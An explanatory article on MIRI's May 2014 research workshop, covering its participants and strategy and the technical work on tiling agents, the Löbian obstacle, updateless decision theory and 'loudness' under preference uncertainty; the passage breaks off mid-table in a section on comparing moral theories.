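# MIRI's May 2014 research workshop in Berkeley

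## Who met, what they set out to do, and what they published

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked in 2014 on the mathematics of safe advanced AI. It held its 7th Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection in Berkeley from 3 to 11 May that year, with nine participants. "Reflection" means reasoning about one's own reasoning, which an AI would have to do well to rewrite its own code safely. MIRI announced that the workshop would focus on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences, and on tiling agents, which would approve of building successors like themselves. The workshop produced two short technical reports. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, wrote one on when an agent would replace itself with another of the same kind. Benja Fallenstein and Nisan Stiennon wrote the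 other, on how an agent should act when it is unsure which preferences are right.

MIRI described all nine participants as veterans of past workshops. The participant lists in its *Research Workshops* confirm this for most of them. Yudkowsky named the four people at the November 2012 workshop in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about the result they found there.

| Participant | Affiliation in the announcement | An earlier MIRI workshop |
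|---|---|---|
| Mihály Bárász | Google | November 2012 |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | November 2012 |
| Benja Fallenstein | University of Bristol | July 2013 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Google | November 2012 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | University of Wisconsin | September 2013 |
| Nate Soares | Google | December 2013 |
| Nisan Stiennon | Stanford | September 2013 |
| Qiaochu Yuan | UC Berkeley | July 2013 |
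| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | November 2012 |

"Veteran" was a generous word in at least one case. Soares first came to a workshop in December 2013, less than five months earlier, and had a job offer from MIRI soon afterwards, according to a post by Soares in MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*. (LaVictoire's affiliation also varies: MIRI's later list has Quixey, a company, in place of Wisconsin.)

### Friendly AI, expected utility and tiling

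The only description of the group's work in the later list is that they "worked on a variety of problems related to Friendly AI". Friendly AI was MIRI's name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way while it improves itself. In an October 2013 discussion, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky expected about 10 percent of the work on Friendly AI to go into the "meta-utility function", the rule by which the AI works out what to value. The other 90 percent would go into building the rest of the AI so that this rule kept working throughout self-improvement. The note on uncertain preferences belongs to the work on the meta-utility function, and the tiling report belongs to the work on the rest of the AI.

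Both reports start from the textbook picture of a rational agent, the expected utility maximizer. Such an agent attaches a number, a utility, to every possible outcome. To judge an action it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is the action and the sum runs over the outcomes o. Suppose one action brings an outcome worth 5 for certain, and another has a 30 percent chance of bringing an outcome worth 20 and otherwise brings nothing. The second has an expected utility of 6, so the agent chooses it.

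The usual source of such numbers is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They started with four axioms about an agent's preferences between gambles. The agent can compare any two gambles. Its preferences are not circular. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Mixing two gambles, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble does not change its preference between them. Preferences that obey these axioms are called VNM preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that for any such preferences there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles exactly as the agent does.

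The third axiom also provides a way to measure utility. If the best outcome A has utility 1 and the worst outcome C has utility 0, the utility of B is the probability of getting A (with C otherwise) that the agent finds exactly as good as getting B for sure. If that probability is 60 percent, B has a utility of 0.6. The values 1 and 0 are arbitrary. With 100 for A and 20 for C, B has a utility of 68, and the agent makes the same choices. In general, multiplying a utility function by any positive number and adding any constant, which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation, doesn't change the ranking of gambles. Similarly, converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

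Rescaling a utility function is harmless when an agent has one settled function, but it causes trouble when the agent must weigh several candidate functions against each other. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) points out that doubling one candidate can change what the agent does, even though that candidate still represents the same preferences.

"Tiling" is MIRI's term. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled self-modification as building a successor, since an agent that rewrites itself is deciding which agent should act next. An agent tiles if its way of deciding leads it to approve a successor that decides in much the same way and has similar goals, and so on through later successors, like a repeating pattern of tiles. This matters for safety because a guarantee about the first version of an AI is of little use if the tenth version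 no longer has the guaranteed property. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, applied the word to the properties themselves, which tile if agents maintain them over time.

The agents in the 2013 paper acted only on what they could prove, which made tiling surprisingly hard. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents a consistent proof system of the usual kind from proving that everything it proves is true. Such an agent therefore has trouble vouching for a successor that relies on the same system, a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle. In the October conversation, Yudkowsky thought it entirely possible that the obstacle would never come up in a real theory of AI, but he valued it as a problem "crisp" enough for other people to start on.

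The announced focus on decision theory also had doubters, including Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director. MIRI (2014) published a paraphrased record of a January conversation between him and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Steinhardt did not expect decision theory to be relevant to AI. Muehlhauser was less skeptical, but suspected that program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to a formal specification, might be more useful.

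### Why MIRI invited only veterans

Muehlhauser also told Steinhardt that MIRI had learned from its workshops that guests picked different pieces of a problem depending on whether they had Friendly AI or a mathematics journal in mind. A capable mathematician could work all day on something very close to MIRI's concerns and produce nothing useful to MIRI. He said that people who kept asking how an AI would use a result had made by far the most new progress.

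By June this had become policy. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) explained that newcomers found it difficult to contribute at the workshops, and first needed better tutorials and more time with the problems. MIRI would therefore separate research from teaching. Research workshops would be mostly or solely for people who had followed the work for a long time, and MIRI gave the May workshop as its example. Everyone else would get an overview of the research agenda, tutorials in various cities, and money to organize their own workshops through a programme called MIRIx. Because the May workshop came before the plan, it was more of a first trial than an application of it.

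The December 2013 workshop had followed the older model. Thirteen people took part, including the mathematical physicist John Baez, and six of them do not appear on any of MIRI's earlier participant lists. They worked on the Löbian obstacle and on combining logic with probability. Fallenstein (2013) explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop* that write-ups from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even in draft, so the participants tried setting aside time during the week and just after it to write up results in "quick and somewhat dirty form". They produced seven short notes.

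The authorship of the notes supports MIRI's reasoning only in part. According to MIRI's published list, Fallenstein wrote three, and Yudkowsky and Stiennon wrote one each. All three people had attended before. Jeremy Hahn of Harvard and Soares, who were both new, wrote the other two. So two of the six newcomers produced a note, compared with three of the seven returning participants. That is a small gap, although the returning participants wrote more notes. Authorship is a crude measure, because a note may record someone else's idea, and several notes built on work done between workshops. Still, a veterans-only rule in December would have excluded Soares, whom MIRI later hired and who became its executive director in June 2015.

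Nor did the change of format bring more on paper. The May group produced two reports to December's seven, though with four fewer people.

A policy of inviting the same few people back also went against advice MIRI had already received. Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave that advice in the October 2013 conversation, whose transcript MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased before release. Karnofsky thought the problem was too big for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained. He believed it had to become an academic field like string theory, with a large, decentralized community of brilliant people, and that MIRI's proper job was to build that field.

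Yudkowsky replied that he would find this more attractive if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an ordinary AI five years earlier. In other words, an open field might spread the dangerous knowledge first. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it.

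Yudkowsky's worry is serious, but it is an argument against openness. It doesn't show that a small group could succeed, which was the point at issue, and Muehlhauser conceded in the same exchange that doubts about this were "quite reasonable". MIRI settled the matter in practice, at least for the time being, in its June plan. It wrote that most of its planned activities would both recruit researchers and help create a field, and that it would put recruiting first where the two aims conflicted sharply.

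The teaching half of the plan grew quickly. According to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), about 25 researchers, most of whom had never been to a MIRI workshop, had already confirmed their interest in an introductory workshop the following summer. Around 85 people had attended a MIRIx event, and MIRI had gone from one full-time technical researcher to four.

Between May and August 2015, MIRI ran six introductory workshops in Berkeley. Each lasted three days, a third as long as the May 2014 workshop, and had nine to eleven participants and a single topic. Three were about decision theory and two about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts one has not yet proved. One was about Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, which is closely related to tiling. Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky, four of the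 nine participants in the May 2014 workshop, were by then on MIRI's staff and attended all six as teachers.

Some people who attended the introductory workshops later moved on to the research workshops. Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant came to the first introductory workshop in May 2015. Both attended the 9th Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection in November 2016, to which MIRI again invited mostly veterans, and Garrabrant had joined MIRI by then. MIRI intended this route when it split the workshops in two, though two cases do not prove that the plan worked, and both people might have become involved anyway.

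### What came out of the nine days

"Loudness: On priors over preference relations", a six-page paper by Fallenstein and Stiennon, appeared first. MIRI's *New report* notice of 30 May 2014, less than three weeks after the workshop closed, called it the first technical report from the meeting and added that others were in progress. Fallenstein and Stiennon described it as a quick write-up of a problem the group had discussed at the workshop.

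Yudkowsky's "Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers" followed on 6 June. MIRI's *New report* notice for it contains a similar credit, to "some work done at MIRI's May 2014 workshop". ("EU" stands for expected utility.)

These are the only two reports that MIRI attributes to the workshop, out of the 14 technical papers and reports it released in 2014. Fallenstein and Stiennon promised a further note on how an agent's uncertainty about its preferences relates to combining the preferences of different people in a society, but MIRI credits no such note to the workshop. Delays were not unusual. For example, MIRI (2014) released a report on a result from its July 2013 workshop in December 2014, seventeen months later.

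Two other reports by participants could be mistaken for products of the workshop because of their dates and subjects. "Tiling agents in causal graphs", by Soares, is dated May 2014, although MIRI released it only in December. Soares (2014) does not mention the workshop and names a different origin, although the report is about tiling and he had just spent nine days at a workshop on the subject. The report translates a proof from an earlier paper by Fallenstein and Soares, "Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence", into the language of causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. Its agents act on proofs, like those of 2013, whereas the agents in Yudkowsky's report maximize expected utility.

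The other is Christiano's "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics", which MIRI released on 23 June. MIRI (2014) listed it next to Yudkowsky's report in its July newsletter, so a reader could easily assume the two belong together. Christiano proposed a practical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and updating them on evidence. The announcement of the May workshop did not mention this subject. In its *New report* (2014) notice, MIRI connected the paper with an earlier report by Christiano and others on the definability of truth. In October 2013, Muehlhauser had traced Christiano's work in this area to the November 2012 workshop.

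## Designing an agent that would choose a successor like itself

Yudkowsky's report is about whether expected utility maximizers tile. He considered one that makes a series of choices and, at every step, also chooses the agent that will make the next choice. He wanted to find conditions under which it would choose another expected utility maximizer.

### Why a proof-based agent can't trust its equal

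The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff dealt with a simpler agent, which has a single goal G and either achieves it or doesn't. Fallenstein restated the agent's rule for acting in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from the December 2013 workshop. The agent takes an action only if it has found a proof, in its own proof system, that the action leads to G.

The trouble starts when such an agent, the parent, considers building a child that uses the same proof system, T:

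1. Building the child is an action, so the parent needs a proof in T that it leads to G.
2. The parent doesn't know what the child will do, but it knows the child's rule. The child will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b leads to G.
3. The parent therefore has to get from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G". For this, T must prove that whenever T proves that b leads to G, b really does, and it must prove this for every b the child might take.
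4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X. So T would prove that every one of these actions leads to G, including the disastrous ones.
5. A proof system like that is useless as a guide to action. In any useful T, the parent can't complete its proof, so it doesn't build the child.

The parent can already check that the child will never act without a proof in T that the action is safe. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Soares's introduction to the paper, suggested that this check would be enough. It isn't, because the parent still can't infer "this is safe" from "T proves that this is safe".

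A parent can often trust a child that uses a weaker proof system, but an AI that relied on this would lose some reasoning power every time it rewrote itself. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories* constructs an endless series of proof systems in which each proves the next consistent, so the line of successors can continue indefinitely. The construction works only for a restricted class of goals, roughly those that a single counterexample would show had not been met, such as "the reactor never overheats".

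In the post announcing the 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained why proofs were attractive despite all this. An AI might rewrite itself many times, so each rewrite should not add an independent risk of catastrophe. If each carried a 1 percent risk, the chance of catastrophe within 100 rewrites would be about 63 percent. Proofs add no such risk as long as their axioms are true.

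Even so, Yudkowsky wrote in the comments that the paper did not even partially solve the tiling problem for agents that reason with probabilities. Logic is monotonic, meaning that new information never overturns what has already been proved, but new information can lower a probability. So a parent that thinks an action is 90 percent likely to work can't assume that its child, knowing more, will agree.

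Fallenstein's note describes a further difficulty for agents that maximize utility. Suppose an agent must choose between options worth 5 and 10, and looks for proofs of what it would get from each. If it takes the 5, then "if I take the 10, I get 1" is true in formal logic, because an "if" statement with a false first half always counts as true. The agent might find a proof of that statement, take the 5 because of it, and so make the statement true. The 2013 agents avoid this problem because they need a proof only about the action they take and never compare it with the alternatives.

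One commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that this work would matter for real AI. The commenter suggested that there might be ten billion equally likely models of what AI will look like, so work on one of them would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model is useful even when it is wrong, because people can then state exactly what it fails to do.

There was some reason for optimism about the probabilistic problem. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong had observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle might not arise. But Armstrong didn't show that any probabilistic agent tiles, and Yudkowsky ran into a different obstacle in his 2014 report.

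### The optimizer's curse

In the report, an expected utility maximizer makes a choice at each stage and then replaces itself with a successor. Yudkowsky analyzed one condition that seemed like it might make these agents tile, meaning that they would choose successors like themselves. According to the abstract in MIRI's notice, maximizing at each stage turned out not to be optimal because of the optimizer's curse.

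James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their illustration. Three options are all worth exactly 0. Someone makes an unbiased estimate of each option's value, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, because it is usually one that is too high by chance. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore expect 0.85 on average and get 0.

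In this illustration, the curse leads to disappointment but not to a bad decision, since the options are equally good. It leads to worse decisions when some estimates are noisier than others, because a noisy estimate is more likely to rank highest by luck. The following example does not come from Yudkowsky's report.

Option A is worth 0.5 for certain. The value of option B is uncertain, and the predecessor's probabilities for it follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The successor will see a reading of B's value that includes an error, also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and will take the reading at face value. To the predecessor, a high reading is partly evidence that B is good and partly evidence of a lucky error. The two variances are equal, so it credits B with half of the reading r:

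E[B | r] = r · 1/(1 + 1) = r/2

| Reading of B | Successor's estimate | Predecessor's estimate | Successor picks | Predecessor would pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A | A |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | B | A |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | B | B |

The predecessor and successor disagree whenever the reading is between 0.5 and 1.0, which happens about 12 percent of the time. When the successor picks B, the reading averages 1.46, but B is worth only 0.73 on average. The predecessor expects this successor to get 0.584, compared with 0.600 for one that picks B only when the reading is above 1.0. So the predecessor would rather not build an agent that picks whatever has the highest estimate.

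The conflict disappears if the successor shrinks its estimates using the predecessor's prior, the probabilities the predecessor had before the reading. Here the successor would halve the reading before comparing B with A. It then picks B when r/2 is above 0.5, or when r is above 1.0, as the predecessor wants. This successor is still an expected utility maximizer, because halving the reading is Bayesian updating for an agent that starts from the predecessor's prior and knows how large the errors tend to be.

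The fix is easy in this case because the predecessor knows in advance what kind of evidence its successor will see and how noisy that evidence will be. A successor worth building will often think of things that its predecessor never considered, and the right correction is then much less clear.

Yudkowsky's own fix was a function called η (eta), designed so that expected utility maximizers should tile. The abstract doesn't define η or state the condition that failed. Yudkowsky called η "extremely artificial" and wrote that the search for the exact necessary and sufficient condition was still going on. Such a condition would identify exactly which maximizers tile, whereas an artificial example shows, at best, that some do.

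### An attempt with logical inductors

Researchers also continued to work on proof-based agents, as in Soares's report on causal graphs. Progress on the probabilistic problem required a better account of uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, but a predecessor that can't work out what its successor will do is uncertain about the result of a computation. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction to address this. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, like prices in a market, and revises them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from its mistakes.

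In 2018 a researcher writing under the name Diffractor tried to use these ideas in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. Diffractor argued that an expected utility maximizer will go on choosing maximizers as successors forever if four assumptions hold:

- The agent attaches the same expected utility to "I take whatever action I choose" as to the particular action it ends up choosing.
- The environment is fair, in the sense that learning that you take an action is not in itself bad news about the action. An environment that predicts what maximizers will do and penalizes exactly that would be unfair, and would give an agent a reason to stop being a maximizer.
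- The agent can work out what a rival program would do next, so it can copy the move without becoming that program. Diffractor imagined an environment that rewards a "hamster dance" whose steps the agent only half remembers. If the agent can't work out the next step, it may do better to turn itself into a program that knows the dance.
- The agent trusts its future estimates. On average, what it expects itself to believe later equals what it believes now, and this remains true if it supposes some further fact.

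The successor in the worked example violates the last of these. If the reading is 0.8, the successor's estimate of B is 0.8 and the predecessor's is 0.4.

This assumption is also the most doubtful of the four. Diffractor called it "emphatically false in general" but found it very plausible for statements whose truth the agent is sure to learn eventually. A commenter objected that logical inductors don't always learn whether a statement is true. For example, they never become certain of a true statement that can't be proved or disproved. Diffractor replied that the argument needed only statements that the agent can check by the next step, but admitted being less confident in the assumption than before.

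Diffractor was not satisfied with the proof either. It relies on exact equalities, which logical inductors only approach over time. It also fails if the agent ever explores, i.e. tries an action just to see what happens. But without exploration, the agent's estimates for actions it never takes become unreliable, and the proof depends on those estimates making sense.

### Updateless agents

Demski and colleagues built their 2025 results on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In the standard example, a being that predicts you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Paying just loses you $10 once the coin has landed heads, but before the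 toss a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45, so a UDT agent pays.

An agent that would refuse to pay on heads has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, but a UDT agent has no such reason because it already follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to. This makes UDT a natural candidate for tiling, but Demski and colleagues knew of no published theorem showing that it tiles.

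Their simplest theorem is for a version called UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation, all at once. It needs one assumption, Policy Fairness: the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another in which the agent behaves identically without modifying itself. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron and then act as if it had. By Policy Fairness the two policies are worth the same, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. (It may be indifferent, so the theorem rules out an incentive to self-modify rather than self-modification itself.)

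Demski and colleagues found this result "not very satisfying", because one enormous calculation settles everything in advance and no earlier agent has to trust a later one. They wanted a theorem consistent with what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had called the Vingean principle, that a theory of trust has to allow for successors whose actions the predecessor can't predict.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, is more promising here because it chooses one response at a time, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask again. It knows that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there's more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red in the other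 round, it will press red in this one. An agent with this problem has a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

To rule out such cases, Demski and colleagues added an assumption called Policy Coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must also judge each of that policy's responses to be at least as good as its own. With both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof replaces every self-modification in the agent's policy with the matching pretence. Policy Fairness implies that the new policy is just as good, and Policy Coordination then implies that each of its responses is at least as good as the one it replaced.

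Demski and colleagues objected to their own theorem on the grounds that the coordination assumption does too much of the work. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, and not because of anything in how it makes them. I think they are right about this, and their next theorem is much more interesting. It replaces the two assumptions with five:

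- **Limited Self-Modification:** a self-modifying action changes exactly one of the agent's other responses and can't force further self-modifications.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** modifying a response is worth the same as pretending to modify it and then responding that way anyway.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions will result.
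- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the response it will judge best in the other situation is also part of the best combination of responses.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the agent values "I will pick the response from the best combination" at least as highly as the best combination it can name now.

Under these assumptions, an agent that forces a particular response on its later self does at most as well as if it forced the best possible response. Forcing the best response is at most as good as letting the later self choose. The agent can conclude this without predicting the choice, so the result is Vingean.

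However, Faith in Joint Argmax is a very strong assumption, as Demski and colleagues acknowledged. They compared it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The assumption in effect rules out the kind of shortfall in the worked example, where leaving the choice to the successor was worth 0.584 and the best rule was worth 0.600. Demski and colleagues also called the limits on self-modification "obviously severe".

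These theorems all give sufficient conditions, not the exact condition that Yudkowsky was looking for, and Demski and colleagues presented them as "mathematical sketches". But they thought any tiling theorem would need some kind of fairness assumption, because otherwise an environment could punish agents for tiling.

Demski and colleagues hoped to use logical induction to make the results more realistic, but it doesn't combine easily with UDT. A UDT agent relies on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine the two did not produce a tiling theorem. Demski and colleagues conjectured that extra constraints on the inductor's beliefs would be enough for one.

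### Agents that learn to trust themselves

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned and undated manuscript that cites work from September 2025, weakens Faith in Joint Argmax. Its agent may undervalue its own future choice by some error ε. The rest of the proof doesn't magnify the error, so self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. If the agent faces the same decisions over many rounds and learns from them, the average error goes to zero under further assumptions.

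An average error can go to zero even if large errors continue, as long as they become rare enough. A vanishing average is therefore a weak guarantee for self-modification, where a single bad rewrite could be permanent. Demski and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

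According to a theorem in the manuscript, the agent's preference for self-modification goes to zero on average if and only if its beliefs about its own choices and rewards become accurate in a certain technical sense. The theorem requires several other assumptions. For example, the agent's choice in one situation must carry no information about its choice in another, and one response must be best whatever the agent does elsewhere.

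Tiling does not require these two assumptions. The manuscript's later theorems do without them if the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. Their proof relies on this exploration, although exploration broke Diffractor's proof. So the theorem gives an exact condition for a restricted class of agents and environments, not the general condition Yudkowsky wanted.

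The manuscript also keeps the limits on self-modification. The agent changes one response at a time and keeps using the same system of beliefs. The case of a successor with its own beliefs and estimates remains an open question. That case is much closer to the one in Yudkowsky's report, where the agent replaces itself entirely.

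## Deciding when the right preferences are uncertain

An agent that tiles passes its preferences on to every successor, so a mistake in them could last indefinitely. Fallenstein and Stiennon asked how an agent should act while it is unsure which preferences are right. They imagined a very powerful AI told to do what people would want if they were smarter and had thought longer. They set aside the extreme difficulty of turning that into a formal goal. Even an AI with a perfect formal goal would be unsure what people would have wanted. It would need a way to choose when its hypotheses disagree, and to decide when to stop and find out more.

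In the model, each hypothesis is a complete set of VNM preferences and has a probability. The agent picks a strategy, which is a plan for every situation it might face. A strategy can include asking a person and then acting on the answer. The agent's actions affect what happens in the world but never which hypothesis is true.

Telling the agent to maximize expected utility is not enough, because its choice can depend on the arbitrary scale of each hypothesis's utility function. Fallenstein and Stiennon mention, without giving numbers, an agent that doesn't know whether to make paperclips or staples. As an illustration, the agent might give "make paperclips" a probability of 0.6 and "make staples" 0.4, and have enough wire for one batch of either. If the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, paperclips have an expected utility of 0.6 and staples 0.4, so the agent makes paperclips.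 Halving the paperclip utility function, so that a batch of paperclips is worth 0.5, lowers their expected utility to 0.3, so the agent makes staples.

### Loudness

Fallenstein and Stiennon showed that the probability of a hypothesis and the scale of its utility function affect the agent's choices only through their product. For each hypothesis m, let scale(m) be the difference between the highest and lowest values of its utility function u. They rewrote every utility function so that it runs from 0 to 1:

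norm(q) = (u(q) − lowest value of u) / scale(m)

The original utility of an outcome q is then scale(m) · norm(q) plus the lowest value. Putting this into the formula for the expected utility of a strategy s gives two sums:

EU(s) = Σ P(m) · scale(m) · E[norm | m, s] + Σ P(m) · (lowest value of u)

The second sum is the same for every strategy, because the agent can't affect which hypothesis is true. It therefore makes no difference to the choice. Dividing the first sum by a positive constant makes no difference either, so they divided it by the total of all the products P(m) · scale(m). Each hypothesis then has a single weight, which they called its loudness:

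L(m) = P(m) · scale(m) / Σ P(m′) · scale(m′)

The agent now maximizes Σ L(m) · E[norm | m, s]. A hypothesis that assigns the same utility to every outcome has a scale of zero, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice, however probable it is.

In the example with the halved paperclip function, the products are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for paperclips and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for staples. Dividing by their total gives loudnesses of 3/7 and 4/7. Very different agents can have these same loudnesses:

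| Probability of "paperclips" | Scale of "paperclips" | Probability of "staples" | Scale of "staples" | Loudnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.4 | 1 | 3/7 and 4/7 |
| 3/7 | 1 | 4/7 | 1 | 3/7 and 4/7 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 3/7 and 4/7 |
| 0.9 | 1/12 | 0.1 | 1 | 3/7 and 4/7 |

All four agents make staples, including the one that is 90 percent sure it should make paperclips.

Loudnesses are never negative and add up to 1, so mathematically they form a probability distribution. They also respond to evidence as probabilities do. A hypothesis may be true in many possible worlds, and the calculation multiplies the probabilities of all these worlds by the same factor. This leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, along with the agent's expectations about what it would observe if the hypothesis were true.

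Suppose the agent can ask an adviser who is right two-thirds of the time, whichever product is right. If the adviser recommends paperclips, the ratio of loudnesses goes from 3:4 to 6:4, and the agent makes paperclips. If the adviser recommends staples, the ratio goes to 3:8, and the agent makes staples. Asking first has a normalized expected utility of 2/3, compared with 4/7 for making staples straight away, so the agent asks unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh this gain. The agent can therefore use the same calculation to decide when to find out more.

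But loudness doesn't measure belief, and its value depends on how utilities are normalized. If staple utilities ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the loudness of staples in the example would fall from 4/7 to 2/5. The agent would still make staples, since it would multiply the smaller loudness by larger utilities.

Fallenstein and Stiennon checked their result only for a finite number of outcomes and hoped it would extend further. Strictly speaking, this leaves out their own paperclip maximizer, since the number of paperclips can be any whole number. A utility function that rises without limit has no highest value, so this method can't rescale it to the range from 0 to 1.

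### Do probabilities still matter?

The result shows that two apparent choices are really one, but not how to make that choice. Fallenstein and Stiennon considered an objection to merging the two. Probabilities have a meaning, and people have intuitions about them. If people also have intuitions about how strong different preferences are, then thinking about probability and strength separately is a good way to arrive at a loudness.

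Fallenstein and Stiennon replied that intuitions about strength are much less clear. They cited the philosopher William MacAskill, whose 2014 thesis argued that there are often grounds for comparing strength across moralities, but they doubted that there always are. The problem is worse for an AI trying to learn another agent's preferences, because that agent's choices show how it ranks gambles but not whether its preferences would be "twice as strong" under one hypothesis as under another. If the scales are arbitrary, so are the loudnesses, however well founded the probabilities are. They concluded that designers might as well choose the loudnesses directly.

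This reply shows that good probabilities are not enough, but it doesn't show that we can do without them. An engineer who learns that an agent gives staples a loudness of 4/7 can't tell whether the agent thinks staples are probably right or has merely put them on a large scale. Evidence could show that the probability is mistaken, but it couldn't correct the scale in the same way, so there is a practical reason to record the two separately.

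### Comparing moral theories

Philosophers face the same difficulty with people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Suppose a policy would halve average wellbeing and quadruple the population. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, favours the policy because the total doubles, while average utilitarianism opposes it. To weigh one verdict against the other, we need to know how a unit of total wellbeing compares with a unit of average wellbeing.

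*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) showed how much depends on the way the stakes of total and average utilitarianism are compared. If their stakes are set equal in a world with one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision that affects the size of the population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If their stakes are set equal in a world with 10<sup>100</sup> people, average utilitarianism determines those decisions.

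One proposal is range normalization, which treats the gap between the best and worst options as equally large for every theory. Ted Lockhart proposed a version of this for moral theories. Fallenstein and Stiennon used the same formula only as a notational convention, and then allowed any loudness. If range normalization is used as a substantive rule, all theories have the same scale, so each theory's loudness equals its probability.

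MacAskill and colleagues rejected range normalization because of cases like this one. Sophie has 99 percent confidence in a utilitarian theory whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1 percent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She can save her family from a murderer by lying. Under range normalization, lying is as bad on the second theory as going from the best outcome to the worst is on the first. If a family of four counts as four happy lives out of a range of twenty billion, the case for lying has a weight of about 0.0000000002 and the case against it has a weight of 0.01, so Sophie must not lie.

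They preferred variance normalization, which gives every theory the same spread of values across all the options, rather than the same distance between its highest and lowest values. Suppose there are ten equally likely options. One theory gives five of them 0 and the other five 1, while a second gives one option 0, one option 1, and the other eight 0.5. Both have a range of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.22. To equalize these, we multiply the second theory's values by about 2.2. If both theories are equally probable, their loudnesses are then about 0.31 and 0.69, rather than 0.5 each. Theories that put every option into one of two classes, such as the ban on lying, therefore lose influence.

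The aim is to give equally probable theories an equal say. One objection is that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that some theories may involve higher stakes. MacAskill and colleagues discussed this objection and disagreed among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare.

They also pointed out a problem with comparing theories directly. A theory might agree with utilitarianism about the value of saving lives but forbid any lie that would save fewer than 10<sup>100</sup> lives. If the two theories are compared in the natural way, by giving a life the same value in both, someone with only 0.0001 percent confidence in the stricter theory would have to let billions of people die rather than tell a lie.

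### An objection from future learning

Any such method needs a set of options over which to measure the range or variance. The obvious set is the options available in the current decision, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, showed that this leads to trouble. Suppose you find two theories, T1 and T2, equally probable. You are about to read a new argument that will raise one of them to 0.6, and you don't know which. The choice you then face depends on which theory the argument favours:

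| The argument favours | Option | Value according to T1 | Value according to T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
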